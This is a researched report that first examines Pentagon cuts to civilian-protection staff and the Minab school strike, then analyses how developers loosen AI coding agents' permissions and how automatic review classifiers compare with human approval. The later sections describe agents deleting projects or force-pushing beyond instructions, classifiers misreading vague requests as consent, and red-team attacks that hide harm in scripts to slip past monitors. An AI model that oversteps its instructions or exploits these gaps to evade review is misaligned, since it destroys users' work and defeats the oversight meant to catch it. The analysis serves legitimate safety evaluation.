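Hegseth has long argued that legalistic rules put American troops at a disadvantage. In a 2024 book, quoted in Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, he complained of "academic rules of engagement" that constrained soldiers. On 30 September 2025 he told hundreds of senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, that he wanted to replace "politically correct and overbearing" rules with common sense and more authority for the people fighting. On 2 March 2026, two days after the US and Israel began bombing Iran, he promised a war with "no stupid rules of engagement" that would not "waste time or lives". The Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war* (2026) reports both the Quantico and the March remarks.

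In his view, needless caution lengthens wars and gets soldiers killed. The Afghan complaints about restrictions added by junior commanders lend this some support. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, also told the Washington Examiner that it was good to constrain soldiers as little as possible.

Hegseth loosened the rules through formal revisions. Early in his tenure he signed a directive easing restrictions on air strikes. General Alexus Grynkewich, then director of operations for the Joint Staff, said in March 2025 that US forces in Yemen could attack a much broader set of targets than under the previous administration. The president and Hegseth had also delegated authority to the operational commander, which let him act faster.

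According to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, the Yemen campaign killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, a toll the Pentagon's annual report confirmed. Two strikes caused most of the deaths, so the total is a poor guide to the typical strike under the looser rules. An extra approval step might still have stopped those two bad decisions.

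Some of Hegseth's remarks went beyond objecting to rules that are stricter than the law, so an argument against excessive caution does not justify them. On 13 March 2026 he promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". In a letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), eleven senators pointed out that international law and the department's own manual forbid declaring that no quarter will be given.

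### The department's reasons for reorganizing

The programme that Hegseth cut, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, consisted mostly of advisers. The Pentagon launched it in August 2022 after heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. It placed specialists in the regional commands to study where civilians lived and worked, and they sometimes argued against proposed strikes. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained staff and collected data. Congress required by law both the centre and a department-wide policy on civilian casualties. Before the cuts, the work cost about $80 million a year, including $7 million for the centre.

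Removing advisers loosens a limit without changing anyone's authority to fire. Troops may still attack only military targets, but fewer people check whether the buildings on the target list are military.

The Army, which ran the centre, called the programme redundant in a February 2025 memo and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it. In May 2025 the department formally asked Congress to drop the requirement for a centre. In December Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, gave a different reason, writing that the centre and the policy should reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction". He did not claim that the programme had failed or endangered troops. A spokesperson later told reporters that the department considers civilian protection in all phases of planning, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*.

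Outsiders can test only one of the reasons given for the cuts, redundancy, because the commands that plan the strikes would know whether their ordinary staff already did the civilian-protection work.

### The commanders' poll

Hegseth asked them in early 2025. Rose and Allam, who write for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, report that he gave the top commanders three options:

- cut 65% of the staff but keep the programme working;
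- keep only a small central office in Washington;
- abolish the programme.

Nine commanders chose the first option. The other two, who oversee the nuclear arsenal and cyber operations, declined all three options and asked to keep the full programme.

Nine commanders chose a 65% cut, but Hegseth had not offered them the option of leaving the programme alone. According to a memo that ProPublica reviewed, they chose it to preserve as much as possible. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, pressed to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine. A 65% cut applied evenly would have left it with five or six.

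Central Command's leaders argued in Hegseth's own terms, writing that the programme made them "more lethal" and that scaling it back would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. Commanders have a bureaucratic motive to defend posts in their own headquarters, but the Joint Staff, which had only two such posts, also disagreed with the Army's memo.

The poll covered only the most senior officers, so it can't show whether platoon leaders or pilots felt hindered. Generals also defended the Afghan directives while their troops complained about them. In 2025 the generals' political superior agreed with the complaint, although no published survey shows how many soldiers did.

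### How deep the cuts went

The civilian-protection staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen by the time the Iran war began, a cut of roughly 88%, and some of those who remained worked part-time. The centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). It still had nine in July 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Hegseth also replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that helped limit harm during operations.

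ProPublica reports that Central Command's civilian-protection staff fell from 16 to one, while the senators' letter of April 2026 gives a fall from ten to one. Neither source explains the difference, but the letter specifies full-time staff, so the figure of 16 may include unfilled posts or people who also had other duties. The senators cite reports that the command then brought in more staff for the Iran war, so the figure of one applies to the start of the war and perhaps not for long afterwards.

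### A policy without the people to carry it out

The audit by the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2026) is the best record of how the cuts happened. Its evaluators worked from October 2024 to September 2025, so they saw the programme before and after the change. In February 2025 they judged that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, although the report's appendix lists six as mostly completed and five as partly completed. By July 2025 they rated all 11 at risk.

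Hegseth had not announced a decision on the programme's future by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped work on it. The Army ended funding for a database of civilian harm, and the steering committee did not meet after December 2024. An official at one command said it had shed most of its specialists and their duties by March 2025. Another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

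This was largely an informal loosening because the written policy and the laws behind it stayed in force, though the department openly proposed some of the cuts in its budget. It spread much as the restrictions did in Afghanistan, where officers guessed how much caution their general wanted and added more. In 2025, officials guessed that their superior wanted less caution and acted before he had decided.

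The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires. Colby replied that the department had appointed the senior official the law calls for, that the centre still had full-time staff, and that he saw no need for a compliance plan. The evaluators answered that the official must also oversee the policy and that the centre must perform specific tasks, and they left their recommendation open. On a plain reading of those duties, the evaluators' position is stronger than Colby's.

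The audit also contains evidence that the programme was struggling before Hegseth arrived. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to settle which office was responsible for each task. Users who tested the harm database found it unusable. The programme would therefore have missed some of its deadlines under any secretary.

Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, nonetheless called the audit a "whitewash" that played down the damage, The Intercept (2026) reported. Bryant had defended US strike cells against the *New York Times* in 2022, so he is hardly hostile to air power, but he also lost his job in the cuts.

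Joint Staff and command officials told the evaluators that the cuts raised the risk of civilian deaths and failed strikes and put US troops in more danger. This is informed opinion, which the evaluators did not test against casualty records. They finished their fieldwork five months before the Iran war.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, at least two air strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while it was in session. *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (Pfeiffer, 2026) reports at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and the senators' letter cites a figure of 175 children and teachers. President Trump at one point blamed Iran, without evidence. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation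 found the US responsible.

The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and stood next to a Guards facility. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, says Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on artificial intelligence contributed to the attack.

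If planners believed the building still belonged to the base, it would have looked like a lawful target under either strict or loose rules of engagement. Looser rules could have contributed by speeding up approval or reducing the number of people who saw the target, but no published finding shows that they did.

The staff cuts are a more plausible cause, because Central Command had warned that they would lead to misidentified targets. Suppose, for illustration, that planners have 2,000 targets and comparing each one with recent images takes two hours. Sixteen specialists working 40 hours a week would finish in about six weeks, while one would need almost two years.

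Nobody has shown that the specialists would have checked this target or had newer images. US forces also made similar errors before the cuts. In 2015 they bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and in 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed a man they had mistaken for a bomber, along with nine other people.

Several public statements link the cuts to the strike on the school, but none establishes that the cuts caused it. In a resolution to impeach Hegseth, introduced in September, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie noted that the strike came after the cuts (quoted in DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the total number of civilians harmed over the previous year,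 but that claim is not specific to the school.

Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed* lists reductions in civilian-protection teams among the Pentagon report's findings. Al-Ahed is a partisan Lebanese outlet paraphrasing Bloomberg, and the Bloomberg article, as published in the Straits Times, does not include that finding. No reliable source found so far shows that either the cuts or the looser rules caused the strike.

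The Pentagon's full report might settle the matter if it records who last checked the target, when, and with which images. Officials told Bloomberg, whose report the Straits Times carried, that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. Staff at the civilian-protection centre cannot supply these details because, according to Turse, the department prevents them from investigating major incidents such as this one.

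### Central Command's memo and the proposed restoration

On 14 May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, dismissed reports of civilian casualties in Iran and said the US had no way to corroborate reported strikes on schools and hospitals. The unfinished harm database was meant to help check such reports, although given the test results it might not have been ready.

Cooper took a different tone in a memo dated 26 May, which became public in June. He told his forces that protecting civilians was part of how they planned, chose targets and fought, and that the law of armed conflict was "not a constraint on our lethality". His spokesman called the memo a "general reminder". The reported passages restate existing law and add no checks or staff, so the memo may have influenced officers' judgement but did not restore what the cuts had removed.

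Colby had already proposed a partial restoration in an April 2026 memo to Hegseth, four months after telling the inspector general that no compliance plan was necessary. He recommended a programme with 70 full-time staff, under which all the regional commands could rebuild their teams and the centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders Hegseth had polled endorsed the idea, and one official told ProPublica that the programme would be "dead" without them.

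Seventy posts would be about 35% of the original staff, the share the nine commanders had tried to save in early 2025. But Colby justified the number by the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay victims, which all happen after a strike, while Central Command had mainly wanted help identifying targets beforehand. Whether the new teams would help identify targets probably matters more than whether they have 70 people or 80.

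Hegseth does not appear to have announced a decision on the proposal. In September the US sent no delegation when the civilian-protection forum it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters. Central Command held its own symposium on the subject in October. By then both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force the release of the Minab report, and negotiators were still working on the final bill. Lawmakers had also asked what became of $11.6 million Congress intended for civilian-harm work in the 2026 budget year, according to a July letter from Representative Crow's office (2026). In mid-November the law scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still assessing the strike's legality from the available evidence.

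Even if Hegseth approves the 70 posts, the department will need time to fill them. The centre opened in 2023, and one defence official said it was only "hitting its stride" in late 2024. It lost more than three-quarters of its staff within the following year.

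## How users of AI coding agents loosen permissions in practice

Hegseth's cuts left a public audit and memos that reporters could obtain, whereas a developer can loosen a coding agent's limits with just a click or a line in a settings file on her own machine. Outsiders therefore know about this loosening mainly from figures Anthropic has chosen to publish about Claude Code, settings files developers have left in public, interviews, and reports of damaged files.

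### How often users say yes

Permission prompts are frequent because an agent takes many actions for each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, which suggests around 40 actions. Only some of these would lead to a prompt in Manual mode, because Claude Code can read project files without asking.

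Agents differ in how often they ask for permission to do the same work. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gave four agents 112 small file tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. OpenAI's Codex needed a person to step in 0.4 times per task on average, Claude Code 0.9 times, GitHub's Copilot 1.3 times and Google's Gemini 2.2 times. Codex asks less often because it runs commands in a sandbox and prompts only when a command has to leave it. The test software selected "don't ask again" whenever an agent offered it, so a person who approves commands one at a time would see more prompts.

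Users of Claude Code approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. Anthropic put the share at 93% when it first described auto mode and at 97% in August 2026. It gave no sample or period for either figure, so the increase does not establish that users became less careful. For example, if experienced users approve 99% of prompts and new users approve 89%, the overall rate rises from 93% to 97% when experienced users' share of prompts grows from 40% to 80%, even if nobody changes their habits.

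Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that they do not just accept whatever the agent proposes. But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A developer may want a smaller change or a different code library, and sending the plan back is an ordinary way to discuss the work. Plans are also written in plain language and arrive before the work begins, while permission prompts repeatedly interrupt it.

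An approval rate of 97% could mean that many users click through by reflex, as Anthropic suspects, or that users judge well and nearly all prompts are harmless. If 10 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful and users refuse 3,000, the approval rate is 97% whether they catch all ten harmful prompts or none. Users who refused only the harmful prompts would approve 99.99%, so nearly all the refusals in this example have some other reason, such as a preference for a different command.

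Response times and the share of refusals that concern deletions or uploads would be more informative. Anthropic's two posts on auto mode give neither for real use, but the company did measure attention directly by planting a dangerous command in a test with 1,053 paid testers.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the 97% figure, which it published while announcing that auto mode would replace permission prompts as the default for many customers. Nobody outside the company can check its logs, but a count of clicks is hard to get badly wrong, so that interest is a better reason to doubt Anthropic's explanation of the figure than the figure itself.

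### Rules that approve almost anything

Many users have set rules that stop some prompts from appearing. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for Bash, a program that runs typed commands. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule stays in the settings until someone deletes it, so the share can keep rising even if users write new rules at a steady pace.

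How much a rule allows matters more than how many users have it. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, the rule `Bash(git log *)` allows only `git log` commands, which display a project's history. The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows the `python` command followed by any text. That command runs whatever Python program the agent gives it, whether the agent types the program into the command or saved it in a file earlier. Such a program can delete folders, read stored passwords, send data to a website or start another program, so the rule lets the agent do nearly anything the user could do on that machine.

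Other rules do little to close this gap. Claude Code checks the parts of a chained command separately, so the Python rule would not approve `python report.py && rm -r data`, which runs a script and then deletes a folder. But the script could delete the folder itself, and a rule denying `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would not stop it. Auto mode therefore ignores broad rules like the Python one, according to Anthropic, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

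Anthropic's figures for these broad rules are ambiguous. It writes that 5% allow any shell command and "another 43%" have rules for Python, Node or similar programs that amount to the same thing. If those are shares of all active command-line users, 48% had a rule that permits almost anything, and about 1.5% had only narrower rules. If they are shares of the 49.5% who had written a rule, about 24% of all users had a broad rule. On either reading, at least about a quarter of command-line users had given their agent nearly unlimited shell access.

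An outside count by the security company UpGuard (2026) gives some support to the lower figure. Of the 18,470 Claude Code settings files it collected from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% any Node command (Node runs JavaScript programs) and 2.6% any Bash command. Some files probably had more than one of these rules, so between 14.5% and 31.5% had at least one. That range is closer to 48% of people with rules than to the 97% that the higher reading implies.

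But UpGuard counted files, and one developer may have a file for each project. If 30% of files contain a broad rule and the files are independent, a developer with three projects has about a 66% chance of having at least one such file. UpGuard also counted only three programs, five months before Anthropic's data. Its count confirms that broad rules are common but doesn't show which base Anthropic used.

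The sample may also be unusual, because developers normally keep these files out of shared projects and those who published them may be less careful than most. UpGuard sells security services, so it has a reason to stress danger. It reports, for example, that 29% of files allowed any `find` command, which can delete files or start other programs. But according to Anthropic's current guide, a rule covering `find` does not approve those uses, so some of these rules now permit less than UpGuard warned.

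UpGuard reports that Claude Code may itself offer a broad rule after a user has approved several similar commands. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a chained command, the program can save up to five rules at once. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule denying anything, perhaps because Claude Code offers to save allow-rules during the work, while users have to think of deny-rules themselves.

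### Switching the prompts off

According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command. A developer who once stopped the prompts for `npm test` counts the same as one who never sees a prompt, so the figure is good evidence that most users have reduced their prompts in some way, but poor evidence of how many run an agent without limits.

Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. This is a better measure of current habits, but it counts sessions rather than people. If one developer runs 30 sessions a week in bypass mode and nine others each run ten with prompts, a quarter of the sessions bypass the prompts, but only one developer in ten does. The figure excludes sessions that switched to bypass mode later. It includes sessions inside sealed containers, where Anthropic recommends the mode, and Anthropic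 does not give their share.

Full automatic approval is more common among experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

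Anthropic interprets the two changes together as a shift in strategy. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that more automatic approval need not reduce supervision. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and can react before the action finishes, and a command that overwrites a shared code branch can finish in a second.

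The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product. People who have run 750 sessions probably found that the agent worked well, while someone whose files it destroyed in the first week may have stopped using it. If cautious or unlucky users leave, average use of automatic approval rises even if no individual user changes their behaviour.

### What practitioners say about their approvals

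Usage records don't show why someone approved a request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they understand their agents, answer permission requests and supervise the work. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, chose people with varied roles and experience, and stopped when new interviews produced no new themes. Nine participants worked in Sweden, and 12 used Claude Code.

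The researchers then turned the interview findings into a survey. Of the 115 practitioners whose complete responses they kept, 107 had noticed agents asking for permission or were unsure whether they had. Of those 107, about 51 (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 36 (33.6%) said they skimmed them and 22 (20.6%) said they approved by default. These add up to more than 107, so some people chose more than one answer. In response to another question, 36 people said they had become less careful over time.

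Most respondents said they read selectively, with 76.6% checking requests more carefully if they involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% if they were unexpected. If they really behave this way, they are close to the policy the review-cost model recommends, which is to focus on the few commands that carry most of the danger.

People probably overstate how careful they are with permissions. Asked about their attention in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. At least 24 people therefore said they paid close attention but did not say they read carefully. For file deletion, Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% were less likely to grant permission and 23.4% would never grant it, yet 22.2% of UpGuard's settings files let the agent run any `rm` command without asking. The two samples contain different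 people, so this does not prove that anyone broke a personal rule, but it is a reason not to assume that people follow the limits they state.

Interview participants approved requests for several reasons that had little to do with trust. One worried about permissions until the requests became familiar, but "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that if he had three hours to deliver something, he would read nothing and test the result afterwards. A third complained that reading every request defeated the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some of them might have refused the same requests if they had been less busy.

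Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A system that learns from past clicks could turn approvals a user gave during one hurried afternoon into a standing permission. "Don't ask again" at least requires a separate choice, although a tired user may make it just to end the interruptions.

Some repeated approvals do reflect confidence the agent has earned. In the survey, 31.8% of respondents supervised an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. A good record is a reasonable basis for worrying less about everyday mistakes, which the user would soon have seen, but not about rare disasters.

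Many practitioners replace the prompts with another form of supervision, like the office workers who wrote down their passwords and then guarded the paper. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected the agent as it worked, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. These groups overlap, so some practitioners evidently use different methods for different tasks. Checking at the end can catch a badly written function, but it is too late if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

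Three of the 18 interviewees paid less attention to prompts in a controlled environment because they relied on the sandbox. This is reasonable only while the sandbox protects them. Among the failure reports they collected, Zhong and colleagues found 41 in which a sandbox did not suit the work, for instance because it blocked test programs. They argue that repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it altogether. A developer could therefore start paying less attention to prompts and then disable the sandbox, as Rasmussen's account predicts, although neither study followed one person through both steps.

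The survey relied on a small sample of volunteers who described their own behaviour. It was advertised through industry contacts, Reddit and other social networks, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. The researchers, however, were not presenting a product of their own, whereas Anthropic was promoting auto mode, UpGuard sells security services, and Zhong and colleagues had built a new file system to replace most command prompts.

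### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues also studied what happens when agents misuse their access to files. They collected 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of software vulnerabilities (11). The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). They exclude duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

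The researchers read 100 reports to define categories of cause and harm. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause damage.

The researchers judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often through "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"), a nickname for bypass mode. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. Six reports had both problems. Most reports had more than one cause. The model's mistakes contributed to 168, and failures in the surrounding program, such as filters that the agent could get around, contributed to 218.

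The reports come from GitHub issues, which people file to get a product fixed. They have a reason to describe the product's failure and little reason to mention that they approved the command without reading it, so the 80 and the 31 may be too low.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how many sessions ran without prompts over those two years, or how many of them ended well. The 80 automatic approvals make up 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The similarity of these percentages doesn't show that switching off prompts adds little risk, because the first covers 13 products and includes flaws that never hurt anyone, while the second covers only Claude Code at a later date.

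Comparing the rates of serious damage in sessions with and without prompts would answer the question. If 25,000 of 100,000 sessions ran without prompts, and each group had 20 cases of serious damage, the rate without prompts would be 0.8 per 1,000 sessions, three times the rate of 0.27 with them. An analyst would still have to allow for differences in the work, since users may switch off prompts for longer tasks or inside containers where less can go wrong. Only the companies that run the agents are likely to have the session counts.

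The reports are better evidence of how damage happens. In one, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues cite the case to show how a restrictive policy can lead users to disable protection. The user had a sensible reason for the change, but the permission outlasted the cleanup, like the passwords that employees kept after leaving their company.

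A prompt might have saved the project, but only if the user could have understood it. The researchers describe a case in which Codex, asked to replace one word in a file, requested approval for a script of several commands that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards. Other prompts show a short command that doesn't reveal its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but it runs whatever code is in the file. Under the review-cost model, such prompts make careful reading less worthwhile, because a user who reads every word still has little chance of catching the harm.

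Most people would probably have refused if the Cursor agent had explicitly asked to delete the main source folder, but a request to run a clean-up script it had written would have looked like the job the user had given it.

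## Human approval and automatic checks compared in tests

Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, uses a second model rather than the user to judge commands. In Anthropic's main test, that model stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands, while people stopped 14%. Outside researchers found that the check let most of the harm through when they hid it inside scripts or left the user's request vague.

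### What the check receives

Anthropic calls the second model a classifier. Most edits inside the project folder skip it because a developer can usually undo them through version control, the record of a project's earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless one of the user's own rules already allows or blocks them.

Auto mode ignores broad allow-rules, including those for every shell command, for interpreters such as Python and for package managers' run commands. Narrow rules, such as the one for `npm test`, still apply. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that even a narrow rule can allow a destructive argument its author didn't foresee. An optional setting sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds a short wait to each.

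The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's written instructions, but Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the output of its commands. If the agent wrongly concludes that it may delete a folder, its reasoning therefore cannot influence the classifier, and text on a malicious web page cannot reach the classifier directly. The drawback is that if the agent cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. A separate scan checks incoming content for prompt injection (instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads) and adds a warning for the agent.

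Review has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags something, the second reasons about the same material at length. In tests that Anthropic published with its description of the design, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of employees' harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure represents about nine misses in 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

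In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it identified a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, as dangerous, but treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for it.

### Blocks that a user can lift

Users can override some of auto mode's blocks but not all of them. A hard denial applies whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending private data outside the user's trusted systems, and a user who still wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A soft denial covers actions such as force-pushing or deploying to a live service, and the user can override it by naming the exact action. For example, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but a general request to clean up the repository does not.

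When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action Claude Code asks about. Users cannot change these thresholds.

A developer may write her own list of hard denials, but if she leaves out the entry that stands for the defaults, she deletes the built-in rule against sending data out. Her personal exceptions can also override her company's soft denials, but not its deny-rules. A limit can also disappear without a change in settings. If a user tells the agent not to push code, the classifier enforces this by rereading the conversation before each decision. But Claude Code condenses long conversations, and the instruction can be lost if this removes the message, according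 to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. The guide recommends a deny-rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a comparable system, Auto-review, for its Codex agent in April 2026. Codex normally runs commands inside a sandbox. When a command needs to leave it, a separate agent judges the request in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. Codex finds another way to proceed after four of the seven refusals and stops to ask the user about the other three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720.

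According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review doesn't loosen the sandbox and doesn't run for actions the sandbox already allows. It may therefore never check a command that wipes the project's source folder, whereas Claude Code would normally send the same command to the classifier.

Auto-review denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, and approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI's own users had approved. The second figure treats users' approvals as correct. If many of those users approved by reflex, the figure is weak evidence that the reviewer approves the right requests, though it does show that the reviewer will rarely annoy users. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees.

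### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Auto mode judged the same commands.

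Anthropic reports that testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
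| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human approval and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors were unrelated to auto mode's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught six, so the missed commands were probably harder for people to recognise too, which would make a hurried person a weak backup for auto mode.

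Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. In the earlier invented example of the cost of reading prompts, a three-second glance that catches 17% of harmful commands is worthwhile once the loss at stake exceeds about $4,900. At 5%, the threshold rises to about $16,700, so tired users have even less reason to look. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

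Fatigue also can't explain most of the gap. Testers missed about five commands in six even when they were fresh, so on these figures, showing them fewer prompts would not have brought them close to 89%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A developer who might wreck her own database would probably look harder and know better which files matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many that cause harm in practice. The testers may therefore have caught dangerous commands more or less often than developers would. The experiment is strong evidence that people paid to work through prompts stop reading them, and weaker evidence of how often a developer with something at stake would catch the same command.

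The test also favours the classifier. The planted commands did not come from an agent trying to do what the tester had asked, so the conversation contained little that the classifier could mistake for consent, its usual weakness. Anthropic does not report how many different commands the vendor used. If it used only ten, each shown to about 105 testers, the result would be based on ten judgements rather than 1,053, and a check that consistently missed one command would score about 90%.

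Anthropic ran the study and sells the product, so an independent repeat would be useful. But the gap between 14% and 89% is too wide for small design choices to explain fully. The published result doesn't include a count of false alarms, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manually approved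 sessions had the higher rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode produces 63 seriously harmful sessions. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, the share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions are flagged more often, the share is 2.4%, although the number of seriously harmful sessions is the same. Anthropic would need to publish harm per 1,000 sessions of each kind to rule this out.

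Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so developers who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work in Manual mode, which would make it look worse. People may also have given auto mode longer tasks with more chances to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse. Some manual sessions probably ran under broad allow-rules, so nobody reviewed the commands that mattered. The comparison therefore describes Manual mode as people use it, and it cannot establish that the mode caused the difference.

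Anthropic's rollout allows a better comparison. In August it changed the default for individual and Team plans but left Enterprise customers on Manual for a while longer. If serious harm per session had fallen on the individual and Team plans and stayed level on Enterprise, the new default would be the likely reason, because comparing each group with its own earlier rate removes lasting differences between them.

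### Attacks built to get through

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

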